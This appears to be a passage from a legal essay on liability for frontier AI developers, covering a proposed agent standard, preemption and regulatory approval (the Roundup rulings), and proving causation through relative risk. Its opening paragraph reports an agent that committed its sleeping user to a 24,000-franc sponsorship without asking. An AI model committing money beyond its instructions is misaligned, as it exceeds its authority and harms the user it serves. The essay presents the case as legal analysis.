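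*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a more concrete test for agents. A "Reasonable Agent" would ask for confirmation before any high-risk action, disclose how uncertain its advice is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Under Yao's standard, a developer that let the agent agree to this without asking him might be liable. A jury would not need to understand machine learning to check whether the agent had a confirmation step.

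But Yao acknowledges that users may learn to click through confirmations without reading them. Nobody has tested whether the four features prevent harm. The developer also controls the logs that might prove its fault, so Yao would let courts count missing or doctored records against the developer. The standard is also designed to protect users from agents that exceed their instructions. Confirmations would not stop a criminal who wants the agent to attack a hospital, because the criminal would approve every step.

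### Liability and the search for risks

All these rules could discourage developers from looking for danger. In the $50 million example, the jury knows that the risk was 2 in 1,000 only because somebody estimated it. If the developer had never made the estimate, the claimant would have less evidence that the harm was foreseeable or that the model caused it. A developer that made the estimate and released the model anyway might face punitive damages. Ramakrishnan draws on the history of toxic chemicals, whose manufacturers had similar reasons not to test. The comparison is worrying because outsiders depend heavily on frontier developers to discover what their models can do.

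The same problem affects how a company releases a model. If users reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer can keep records that link the model to a cyberattack. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Liability can therefore favour publishing, the riskier kind of release. Strict liability does not solve this, because the claimant must still prove causation. Negligence offsets it slightly, because if the claimant does prove which model was used, a jury can treat the decision to publish it as careless.

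A court could also treat the failure to test as a breach in its own right, because a reasonable developer would have investigated. This helps the claimant only if they can show that a test would have revealed the danger and led to a safer release. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures add extra damages when a liable developer had failed to investigate harms or hire independent auditors, and make its directors personally liable after a catastrophe. These penalties would discourage ignorance, but they would apply only after a successful lawsuit, which a developer might hope to avoid by not knowing too much. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their models before any harm occurs and give independent parties the power to check that they do.

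## Relying on compliance with regulation as a defence

Suppose the law did require frontier developers to investigate their models, and a regulator reviewed the results and allowed a release. If the model later caused a disaster and victims sued, the developer would cite that approval in its defence. American judges would normally treat the approval as evidence that the developer took reasonable care, but a jury could still find that it had not. The approval would defeat the claim outright only if federal law displaced the claim or a legislature had made compliance a complete defence.

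### Breaking a safety law and obeying one

In Martin v. Herzog (1920), a man was driving a buggy at night without the lights New York law required when he died in a collision with a car. His widow sued the car's driver. New York's highest court held that travelling without lights was negligence in itself, and that jurors had no power to overlook it. Lawyers call this rule negligence per se, and claimants use it against defendants who have broken safety laws.

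The breach must have caused the injury, and the law must aim to prevent that kind of injury. In Gorris v Scott, an English case from 1874, a storm swept sheep off a ship whose owner had not put them in the pens that the law required. Pens would have saved the sheep, but the sheep's owner lost the case because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading. In some American states, a breach is only evidence of negligence, or creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut.

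If a developer breached California's frontier AI law by ignoring its own published safety plan, a claimant might argue negligence per se. They would have to persuade the judge that the legislature meant to set a standard of care for victims' benefit, and not just to inform the public and the state.

Under the Restatement (Third), complying with a statute is evidence of care but does not rule out negligence. Most safety rules are minimums written for ordinary conditions, so someone who drives at the speed limit in thick fog may still be negligent. However, a defendant is not negligent under the Restatement for omitting a precaution that would have been illegal.

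The European Union's new Product Liability Directive takes a similar approach. It covers software and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. A manufacturer is not liable if complying with legal requirements caused the defect, but compliance alone is not a defence. If the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the injury, the court presumes that the product was defective.

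### How a court tests for preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, including state damages claims. A judge usually starts with the text of the federal statute. Under express preemption, a clause in the statute overrides certain state rules, and the judge must decide whether that clause covers the claim. The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), a case about weedkiller, on this question.

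If no clause settles the matter, the judge asks whether Congress implicitly displaced the claim. Field preemption applies when federal law covers a subject so fully that it leaves states no room to regulate. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state duty would obstruct what Congress or the regulator was trying to achieve. Many statutes contain a savings clause, which preserves some or all state claims.

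Even complete federal control over safety may not bar claims for damages. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that the federal government occupies the field of nuclear safety. A year later, in Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee, it let a jury award punitive damages under state law over a worker's plutonium contamination, because Congress had assumed that people injured by nuclear material would still be able to sue.

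### Whether the regulator had weighed the risk

Alexis Geier hit a tree in a 1987 Honda that had seatbelts but no airbag. After losing the airbag case in 1983, the Transportation Department had required automatic protection in only some 1987 cars. It wanted to introduce a mix of devices gradually, partly because it feared a public backlash against airbags. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a state-law duty to install airbags would obstruct that plan. A savings clause in the statute preserved common-law claims, but the majority held that it did not protect a claim that conflicted with a federal goal.

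Eleven years later, in Williamson v. Mazda, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a later version of the same standard, which let manufacturers fit either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt on a minivan's aisle seat. Thanh Williamson had died in a seat with only a lap belt. The Department had considered requiring the safer belt in those seats but doubted that it was worth the cost. The Justices let the family's claim proceed because the Department did not particularly want to preserve the manufacturers' choice. They reasoned that if every such judgment about cost displaced state law, federal minimum standards would become maximums.

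For conflict preemption, the regulator must have weighed the risk and also had a reason to keep the less safe option available. Express preemption can be easier to establish, because Congress has already said it wants uniform rules.

The medical device statute has such a clause. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), a balloon catheter had burst inside a patient's artery. The FDA had approved the device after a full safety review, and the manufacturer could not change the design or label without permission. Such reviews took an average of 1,200 hours per application. The Court held that this approval displaced the patient's claims. In 1996 it had reached the opposite result for a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared as equivalent to an older device. Such clearances took about 20 hours and did not fully examine safety.

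Federal law has no comparable clause for prescription drugs, which is one reason the manufacturer lost in Wyeth v. Levine (2009). The approved label warned of gangrene if the drug entered an artery, but did not forbid the risky injection method that injured Diana Levine. FDA rules let Wyeth strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, so to win, it needed clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the change. In Merck v. Albrecht (2019), the Court added that a manufacturer must have fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning.

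In Bates v. Dow Agrosciences (2005), Texas peanut farmers said that a weedkiller had stunted their crops in certain soils. The EPA had not checked whether the weedkiller worked. The Court held that the farmers could sue if the state-law labelling duty matched the federal ban on misbranded pesticides, meaning those with false labels or without necessary warnings. It did not decide whether the same reasoning applied when the EPA had specifically examined a danger and approved a label without a warning about it.

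### Roundup and the approved label

John Durnell used Roundup, Monsanto's weedkiller, for about twenty years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. The EPA first approved the label in 1974. Since 1991 it had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, the active ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer, and it kept that view after an international cancer agency disagreed in 2015.

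In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two. The pesticide statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. Both sides accepted that a duty enforced through a damages claim is a state requirement. Justice Kavanaugh held that the approved label was a federal requirement. The EPA may register a pesticide only if it determines that the label contains every necessary warning, and the manufacturer must then use that label until the EPA approves or orders a change. Durnell's claim would have required a warning that the approved label lacked, so the statute barred it.

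Kavanaugh considered *Riegel* decisive because the device statute has almost the same clause as the pesticide statute. He distinguished *Bates* because the EPA had not reviewed whether the farmers' weedkiller worked, whereas it does review safety. He also thought it unfair to punish a company for using the label the government had told it to use.

Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, argued that the relevant federal requirement was the ban on misbranding, which continues to apply after approval. Under the statute, registration is only "prima facie evidence" of compliance, which can be rebutted, and is not a defence to an offence. Jackson pointed out that in 1999 the EPA approved a Roundup label that did not warn of leaks, then fined Monsanto for misbranding because the product could leak onto users. The EPA had also let manufacturers add cancer warnings to other products at least six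 times without prior approval. Jackson reasoned that if Missouri's duty to warn matched the federal one, it added no requirement of the kind the statute bars.

Jackson's example shows that an approved label can still break federal law, so it is hard to treat the label as the whole of the federal requirement. The majority had the stronger argument from precedent, since a device approval can also be mistaken and still has preemptive force under *Riegel*. The EPA had also weighed this risk several times. But the majority's reasoning that a manufacturer must use the approved label could also defeat claims about other dangers that the EPA barely examined.

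Monsanto's defence also did not depend on the EPA's reasoning being sound. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit had set aside the EPA's 2020 conclusion on glyphosate and cancer because substantial evidence did not support it. The approved label stayed in force, so Monsanto could still rely on it.

### The claims that remain

The ruling concerned labels, and the majority noted that a state could still ban a pesticide. Claimants can also argue that Roundup's design was defective. But Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says the ruling bars those claims too, according to Claims Journal's *Bayer Faces Trial Test of Remaining Roundup Claims After Supreme Court Win* (2026).

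Three women with lymphoma took a design claim against Bayer over Roundup to trial in St. Louis in September. Their lawyer told jurors that the EPA's review was outdated, while Bayer relied on decades of safety assessments by the EPA and other regulators. In October, the jury unanimously found for Bayer (Claims Journal, *Bayer Wins Roundup Trial as Settlement Decision Looms*, 2026). The EPA's assessments may have helped Bayer as evidence even though they had not barred the claim. It is unclear from one verdict how much the assessments mattered, because the women also had to prove that Roundup had caused their cancers.

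Other courts are still working out the ruling's limits. A federal judge in Massachusetts said another user's case might go ahead despite it (Law360, *Mass. Judge Says Roundup Suit May Survive Justices' Ruling*). In October the Supreme Court sent a $28 million California award back for reconsideration (Law360, *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict After Durnell*).

The decision also changed what claimants could expect from a settlement. In November a Missouri judge approved a deal under which Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over two decades, even though the EPA approved Roundup's label. Bayer denies that Roundup causes cancer. Average payments range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on factors such as how people used the product and how ill they became. *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer* (Lieb, 2026) reports that some claimants'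 lawyers called the amounts too small, but others feared that their clients would otherwise get nothing.

The ruling will matter beyond pesticides. The law firm Dechert notes that the Court cited similar clauses in statutes on non-prescription drugs, cosmetics, and meat and poultry. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects companies to invoke the ruling wherever a statute combines an approval scheme with similar wording. A future AI licensing law could combine the two.

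### Expert approval or a jury's verdict

Monsanto's lawyer, Paul Clement, told the Justices, "You shouldn't let a single Missouri jury second-guess that judgment" (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability from popular weed* (2026)). An agency can consider everyone a product affects, whereas a jury sees one injured person and no lawyer represents the people who benefited. Juries can also make conflicting demands. One might penalise an AI developer because its model gave dangerous medical advice, and another because its model withheld advice that would have saved a patient. The developer cannot satisfy both with a single model, and the hindsight experiments suggest that each jury would overestimate how obvious the right choice had been.

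The case for juries depends on how approvals go wrong. The EPA has to review a pesticide's registration only every 15 years, though it can act sooner. Manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, and anyone may petition the EPA for a change and sue if it refuses. But a petitioner has no general right to search the manufacturer's files, whereas someone suing the manufacturer can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. The prospect of damages also gives a company a reason to keep looking for dangers after approval.

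Regulators can be too close to the companies they oversee. Justice Thomas joined the majority in *Durnell* but wrote separately that large companies often lobby for rules that protect them from smaller rivals. He also questioned whether an agency's decision, unlike an Act of Congress, can displace state law.

A more serious problem arises when a company hides test results from a regulator, because the approval then rests on incomplete information. Yet in Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee (2001), the US Supreme Court held that injured patients could not sue under state law for fraud on the FDA, because policing such fraud was the FDA's job. A company might therefore win approval by deception and then use it to defeat its victims' claims, unless the agency discovers the fraud and acts.

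The argument for deferring to regulators is convincing when the regulator has the evidence, has examined the particular danger and keeps its decision up to date. All three conditions would be hard to meet for frontier AI, because developers hold most of the evidence and replace their models quickly.

### A voluntary test, a licence and a safe harbour

The federal government's framework for reviewing frontier models before release is voluntary. Taking part would give a developer useful evidence of care, but the review imposes no federal requirement that could conflict with a state duty. If officials raised no objection, that would not mean they had approved the risk.

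Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine (2002) supports this view. Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat and died when its propeller struck her. The Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided in 1990 not to require them, mainly because it lacked the data to justify a universal rule. The Supreme Court unanimously let her husband sue the engine's manufacturer. A decision not to regulate can displace state law if the agency concludes that nobody should regulate, but the Coast Guard had not concluded that. If an AI agency declined to require a safeguard because the science was immature, its decision would likewise not displace state law.

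A licence could displace claims, depending on its terms. If the regulator examined the $50 million safeguard discussed earlier, rejected it because it would block too many legitimate answers, and barred changes without permission, the developer would resemble the manufacturer in *Riegel*. It would have a strong defence if the statute had a similar preemption clause. If the developer could add the safeguard whenever it liked, its position would be closer to Wyeth's. Developers need to fix newly discovered weaknesses quickly, but the freedom to do so makes it harder to argue that federal law prevented a better precaution.

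States can also limit their own damages law through what lawyers call a safe harbour. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence to certain data-breach claims if they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as NIST's. A Michigan law shielded drug companies from most product liability claims over FDA-approved drugs for nearly three decades before the state repealed it in 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that North Dakota, Georgia and Kentucky have passed laws protecting pesticide makers from failure-to-warn claims.

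AI safe harbours have so far been narrower or have failed to pass. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence if they follow NIST's AI framework, but only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, so the defence does not block ordinary damages claims. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defence to claims for injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified their model. The bill did not become law that year.

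Even a generous state safe harbour would not cover every claim. A model released in California can injure someone in Ohio, and a court there might apply Ohio law. A developer serving the whole country would need protection under every state's law or an Act of Congress. NIST's framework would also be a poor basis for complete immunity, since it sets no acceptable level of risk.

### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

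In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to propose legislation to override them. The order did not repeal any state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and has opposed each federal attempt since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that a president cannot do so alone, but its claim about agencies is too broad under current law, because *Durnell* allowed an EPA decision to override state law. An agency still needs authority from Congress, and no statute gives any agency general power over AI.

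Congress could supply that authority. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026); GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)). By early December Trahan had a revised bill of her own, and Transformer reported that none of the three major proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws.

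The wording of any override would determine whether victims could still sue. In *Sprietsma*, the boating statute displaced any different state "law or regulation", and the Court read this to cover statutes and regulations but not damages claims. In *Riegel* and *Durnell*, the word "requirement" also covered damages claims. A bill aimed at state AI statutes could therefore abolish negligence claims against developers or leave them untouched, depending on a single word. A savings clause would help, but *Geier* shows that a general one may not be enough to preserve those claims.

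### Making approval settle the acceptable level of risk

If a legislature wants regulatory approval to settle how much risk is acceptable, it must first require the regulator to decide that. Each approval should name the dangers examined, such as help with making biological weapons, and state what risk remains and how many people it could harm. The preemption clause should expressly cover damages claims, but only those about the named dangers. Someone harmed by a danger the regulator did not consider could then still take their claim to a jury.

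The statute should let developers strengthen safeguards immediately and notify the regulator afterwards. It should also say that this freedom does not by itself revive claims that regulatory approval had barred. Otherwise, developers might prefer a rule that forbids urgent repairs, because it would keep those claims barred.

Protection should depend on full disclosure. A developer that withheld a relevant test result should lose its protection, and the statute should let the court hearing the damages claim decide whether the developer withheld anything, to avoid the problem in *Buckman*. Approval should also expire when the developer substantially changes the model, when it learns of a serious new danger and does not report it, or after a short fixed period, since the 15-year cycle used for pesticides would be far too long.

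Finally, someone has to pay the victims. When Congress limited claims against makers of childhood vaccines in 1986, it also created a compensation fund, now financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. The fund works because serious vaccine injuries are rare and happen one at a time. An AI disaster that killed 1,000 people could cost $13 billion at the value American agencies place on preventing a death, and it might happen before a similar fund for AI had collected much. The government would have to guarantee the payments or require developers to carry insurance. Otherwise, the people injured would bear the cost of the risk that regulators had accepted.

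## Proving that a probabilistic risk caused the harm

A claimant who has shown that a developer was careless, and that no federal approval bars the claim, must still prove that the carelessness caused the injury. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), a post on a defence lawyer's blog, quotes Judge Jack Weinstein, who oversaw the litigation over the herbicide Agent Orange, on how this burden differs from a regulator's. Weinstein wrote that an agency may ban a substance even if it probably does no harm, but that a court needs a probability of more than 50 percent that the defendant caused the injury. A company may therefore owe no damages for a risk that OSHA would call significant, even after people have died from it.

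Lawyers usually distinguish general causation, which is whether something can cause a type of harm, from specific causation, which is whether it caused this claimant's harm. Proving either usually requires expert witnesses, and the judge decides whether the jury will hear them.

### What the judge asks about an expert

For decades many American courts admitted scientific evidence only if the method was generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court rejected that test for federal courts in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), a case about two boys with limb defects whose mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The Court told judges to check for themselves that scientific testimony is relevant and reliable. They may consider whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether the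 field accepts it.

In General Electric v. Joiner (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, chemicals used in electrical transformers. His experts relied partly on studies in which researchers injected infant mice with massive doses and the mice developed tumours. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts, because a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between an expert's data and conclusion. Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), about a tyre that blew out, extended the judge's duty to screen expert testimony to cover engineers and all other experts.

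Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains these requirements. Many judges still admitted weak testimony and left jurors to decide what it was worth, so an amendment in December 2023 made the burden explicit. The party offering the expert must show that the answer to each of these questions is more likely than not yes:

1. Does the witness have expertise in this subject? In one Roundup case, the Northern District of California found that an expert's report showed no knowledge of the claimant's type of cancer or of its other risk factors.
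2. Would the testimony help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact?
3. Does it rest on sufficient facts or data?
4. Did the expert use reliable principles and methods?
5. Does the opinion reflect a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case?

If the claimant's only causation expert fails, the judge will usually end the case without a trial.

The expert does not have to be right, or even to meet the standard of proof that scientists use. The scientific and legal standards measure different things. The 5 percent threshold in science refers to how often chance alone would produce a result at least as striking if the exposure did nothing, whereas a court wants the probability that the exposure caused the harm, given all the evidence. Barnes (2001), in *Too Many Probabilities*, observes that lawyers new to statistics want to read the two standards as allowing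 a 5 percent and a 49 percent chance of error, which would make science simply stricter.

### Roundup and Tylenol on appeal

Peter Engilis sprayed Roundup at his three Florida homes for about 25 years and developed a form of leukaemia. His expert, an oncologist, used differential etiology, which means listing the possible causes of an illness and ruling them out one by one. He ruled out obesity because Engilis was not obese according to a fact sheet of unknown authorship. Under cross-examination, he admitted that he had never examined Engilis and could not say whether he was obese. He then said that obesity did not cause this kind of cancer anyway, although some published studies had found a link. The trial judge excluded his opinion, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in *Engilis v. Monsanto Company* (2025), confirming that Rule 702 contains no presumption in favour of admitting expert testimony.

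Eleven months later, another appeals court criticised a trial judge for being too strict (*Rutledge v. Walgreen Co*, Second Circuit, 2026). Families in about 550 cases claimed that acetaminophen (paracetamol), the painkiller in Tylenol, had caused autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. The judge had excluded all five of their experts, and the appeals court reinstated three. The most important was Andrea Baccarelli, an epidemiologist who had used the Bradford Hill criteria, a list of considerations for judging whether a statistical link is causal. They include whether studies agree and whether people exposed to larger doses have more disease.

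The trial judge had faulted Baccarelli for analysing autism and ADHD together. The Second Circuit replied that other scientists had done the same, including some at Johnson & Johnson, a defendant. It told judges to take a hard look at whether an opinion is reliable without deciding whether it is correct. It did not decide whether acetaminophen causes either condition. The court also upheld the exclusion of two experts. One of them had said that the risk increases after 28 days of use without explaining how he derived this from the studies.

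Alexander (2026, *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal*) argues that the court weakened the 2023 amendment by asking whether the experts' methods were generally accepted instead of whether the experts had applied them reliably. The criticism is partly fair, because the court relied heavily on what other scientists had done. But it also examined how Baccarelli had handled the weaknesses of individual studies, and it rejected the two experts whose reasoning it could not follow. The court later refused to rehear the case (Law360, *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits*).

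Judges can consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* for help with the science. The Second Circuit quoted the manual's advice that epidemiology cannot prove causation deductively but can justify "a very strong inference". Dechert notes that the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies published the fourth edition on December 31, 2025. Parts of the manual are disputed. By February 2026, the Federal Judicial Center's version no longer included the chapter on climate science, though the National Academies' version still did, according to Tortini's *The Reference Manual's Chapter on Expert Witness Testimony Admissibility* (2026).

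### Why the risk has to double

Suppose that 1,000 in every million people develop a disease without being exposed to a chemical. Relative risk (RR) is the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable unexposed people. A million exposed people would have 1,000 × RR cases. Of these, 1,000 would have happened anyway, so the chemical accounts for 1,000 × (RR − 1). The share of exposed cases due to the chemical is therefore:

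(RR − 1) / RR

If nothing else distinguishes a claimant from the other exposed patients, the probability that the chemical caused the claimant's illness equals the share of exposed patients' cases that it caused. This probability exceeds one half only when the relative risk (RR) exceeds 2. With an RR of 1.4, the chemical caused 400 of every 1,400 cases, or 29 percent. With an RR of 3, it caused 2,000 of every 3,000, or 67 percent.

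The Bendectin families lost under this rule when their case returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, because none of their experts said that the drug more than doubled the risk. According to a draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005), courts generally let a jury decide specific causation if a sound study shows that the risk more than doubled. Courts disagree about whether a claimant must lose if the increase is smaller.

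The rule could still defeat many of the Tylenol families' claims. Most of the studies Baccarelli used found relative risks between 1 and 2. One pooled analysis found a relative risk of 1.19 for autism, which implies a 16 percent chance that the drug caused a given exposed child's autism. A study that measured the drug in newborns' first stools found a relative risk of 2.43 for ADHD, which implies a 59 percent chance that the drug was the cause. But its margin of error ran from 1.41 to 4.21, so the chance could be from 29 to 76 percent.

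The rule can also let the more harmful of two companies pay less. In the example with an RR of 1.4, the chemical makes 400 people ill in every million exposed, but if the study is the only evidence, all 1,400 patients lose and the company pays nothing. Now suppose that another company's chemical triples the risk of a rare disease that would otherwise affect 10 people in a million. It causes 20 extra cases, but all 30 patients can win, including the 10 who would have become ill anyway.

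OSHA's silica figures show how far the doubling rule departs from regulation. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 workers would die of lung cancer without any silica exposure. At the old limit, OSHA expected silica to cause another 11 to 54 deaths, or 18 to 52 percent of the total. A widow relying on these figures alone would win only if the true number were near the top of that range. At OSHA's threshold of one extra death per 1,000 workers, the chance that silica caused a given lung cancer death would be about 2 percent. A patient with silicosis does not need the doubling rule, because only silica causes that disease.

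### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the study found a true causal effect and measured it accurately, and that the claimant resembles the people studied. The American Law Institute's draft mentions differences in dose, in exposure to other causes, and in characteristics such as age and general health. Evidence about the individual can change the result considerably. If an inherited condition caused 700 of the 1,000 background cases and the claimant does not have it, only 300 background cases remain to compare with the 400 caused by the chemical. The probability that the chemical caused the claimant's illness then rises from 29 to 57 percent. Differential etiology uses this reasoning, but it is weaker when the causes of most cases are unknown.

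The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised a more fundamental objection, that the formula counts extra cases but an exposure can also harm people by making them ill sooner. Suppose that 1,000 people would have developed a cancer at seventy, and a chemical makes them develop it at sixty instead. The number of cases over their lifetimes does not change, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, although the chemical took ten healthy years from each of them. So if the exposure never prevents the disease, the formula gives only the lowest probability consistent with the study.

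Tortini replies in *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) that researchers can calculate relative risk separately for different periods after first exposure. This would reveal the early cases in the example, but it would not show which patients would have become ill later anyway. The objection is scientifically correct but does not give claimants the proof they need. If the probability of causation is known only to be at least 29 percent, it could be 60 percent, but the claimant has to prove that it is. Biological markers may eventually help, but Gold, Green and Sanders wrote in *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation* (2016) that such evidence rarely gives a clear answer about an individual.

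### The same glyphosate studies, different answers

The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic", and the EPA disagrees. They considered many of the same studies, but the cancer agency assessed whether glyphosate could cause cancer at some dose, while the EPA assessed whether it was likely to do so at the doses people encounter. The EPA also considered unpublished industry studies.

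A study of more than 54,000 American pesticide applicators found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. But in 2019 Luoping Zhang and colleagues pooled that study with five others and found that the most heavily exposed people had 1.41 times the usual risk. Under the doubling rule, this implies a 29 percent chance that glyphosate caused a given case in that group.

A jury nevertheless found for Edwin Hardeman that year, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit upheld a judgment of about $25 million. It held that his experts did not need a relative risk above 2 to testify that the association was strong. But in *Bulone v. Monsanto Company*, also in the Ninth Circuit, another claimant lost because the same trial judge had excluded his only expert on general causation. These cases, like the verdicts before and after the Supreme Court's *Durnell* ruling on labels, therefore depended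 on individual witnesses as well as on the studies. A single claimant's win or loss does not establish whether glyphosate causes cancer.

### Ways round the rule

Some courts have relaxed the ordinary rule through the loss-of-chance doctrine, which treats the lost chance of a better outcome as the injury the claimant has to prove. In Herskovits v. Group Health (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had reduced a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39 to 25 percent. He would probably have died either way, but Washington's highest court let the case continue. Courts that accept the doctrine usually award a share of the full damages in proportion to the chance lost, and most of those in America limit it to medical negligence. In 2005, Britain's House of Lords rejected the doctrine in a case about a delayed cancer diagnosis.

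Market-share liability deals with a different gap in the evidence, where the claimant knows which product caused the harm but not which company made it. Judith Sindell developed a tumour that she blamed on DES, a hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy, but she could not discover who had made the pills. About 200 companies had sold DES. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), California's highest court held that if she sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would pay in proportion to its own share unless it proved that it had not made the pills. This approach does not help someone with a relative risk of 1.4, who cannot show that the product caused the harm at all. It also fits AI poorly, because rival models differ in their abilities and safeguards, and a company's market share is weak evidence of whether a criminal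 used its model.

English courts relaxed the requirement to prove causation most for mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. In Fairchild v Glenhaven (2002), several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and scientists could not tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that claimants needed to prove only that an employer had materially increased the risk. The Supreme Court applied this rule to a single employer in Sienkiewicz v Greif (2011). Enid Costello had worked in the office of a factory whose asbestos dust raised her risk 18 percent above the risk from asbestos in the general environment. That increase implies a chance of about 15 percent that the factory caused her cancer, but her family won full compensation.

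The decision relaxed the rule without reducing the damages, so if every similar worker won, employers would pay for more than six times as many deaths as they caused. Proportional damages would avoid this. With a relative risk of 1.4, each of the 1,400 patients would receive 29 percent of their loss, and the company would pay the same total as if it had fully compensated only the 400 people it harmed. The House of Lords adopted a proportional rule in 2006, but Parliament reversed it for mesothelioma within months. The case for proportional damages is strongest when the relative risk is well established. At a relative risk of 1.02, each claim would be worth 2 percent of the loss, which might not cover the cost of bringing it, and most of the money would go to people the company had not harmed.

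### Evidence and presumptions in EU law

EU law lets national courts infer causation from circumstantial evidence. A Frenchman known as Mr W received a hepatitis B vaccine in 1998 and 1999, had symptoms of multiple sclerosis within weeks of his last dose, and later died. Medical research neither established nor ruled out a link. In W v Sanofi Pasteur (2017), the Court of Justice held that a court could still find for him on serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the timing, the absence of the disease in his family, and a significant number of similar reports. But a national court could not treat a fixed list of such facts as automatic proof. Among millions of vaccinated people, some will develop multiple sclerosis soon afterwards by coincidence, and such a rule could wrongly blame the vaccine. French judges found the evidence insufficient, and Mr W's family lost.

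The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives claimants more help. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a claimant does not have to prove that the developer was careless. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of private data. Companies cannot claim under it, nor can people who have suffered only financial loss. The directive excludes free and open-source software unless somebody supplies it commercially.

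A claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer does not comply, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

A further presumption addresses technical complexity, and the Directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example. If a claimant would still find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link after disclosure, but shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The lower standard of proof may help claimants most in countries such as Germany, where judges normally require near certainty. But the Directive does not define "likely",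 and a court would struggle to apply that word to a 29 percent chance.

It is also unclear how the Directive applies to bad advice. Its preamble says that information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, the Court of Justice held that printing dangerous health advice about grated horseradish did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer could argue that an answer is also only information. A user could reply that the defect lies in the software that produced the answer. The user's argument seems better when the software gives similar bad advice to many people.

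### What chat logs can and cannot prove

A chatbot user may have a complete transcript that can show what the model wrote, when the user read it and what the user did next, while a factory worker rarely has a full record of silica exposure. That makes some AI cases more like car crash cases than cancer cases, because jurors can follow the events without a statistical study. A developer that destroys logs after a lawsuit begins may face penalties.

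It is harder to prove what the user would have done otherwise. After sixteen-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in 2025, his parents sued OpenAI and quoted from months of his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI relied on the same logs to reply that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Jurors in a social media case faced a similar question when they had to separate the effects of an app from everything else in a young person's life.

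Developers could sometimes measure the effect across many users, because they often release a new version to some users before others. Suppose that 14 in a million users of the original version suffered a serious injury, compared with 10 in a million users of a safer version, a relative risk of 1.4. A study would need about 12 million users of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The largest services have enough users, but their developers seldom learn what happens to people offline.

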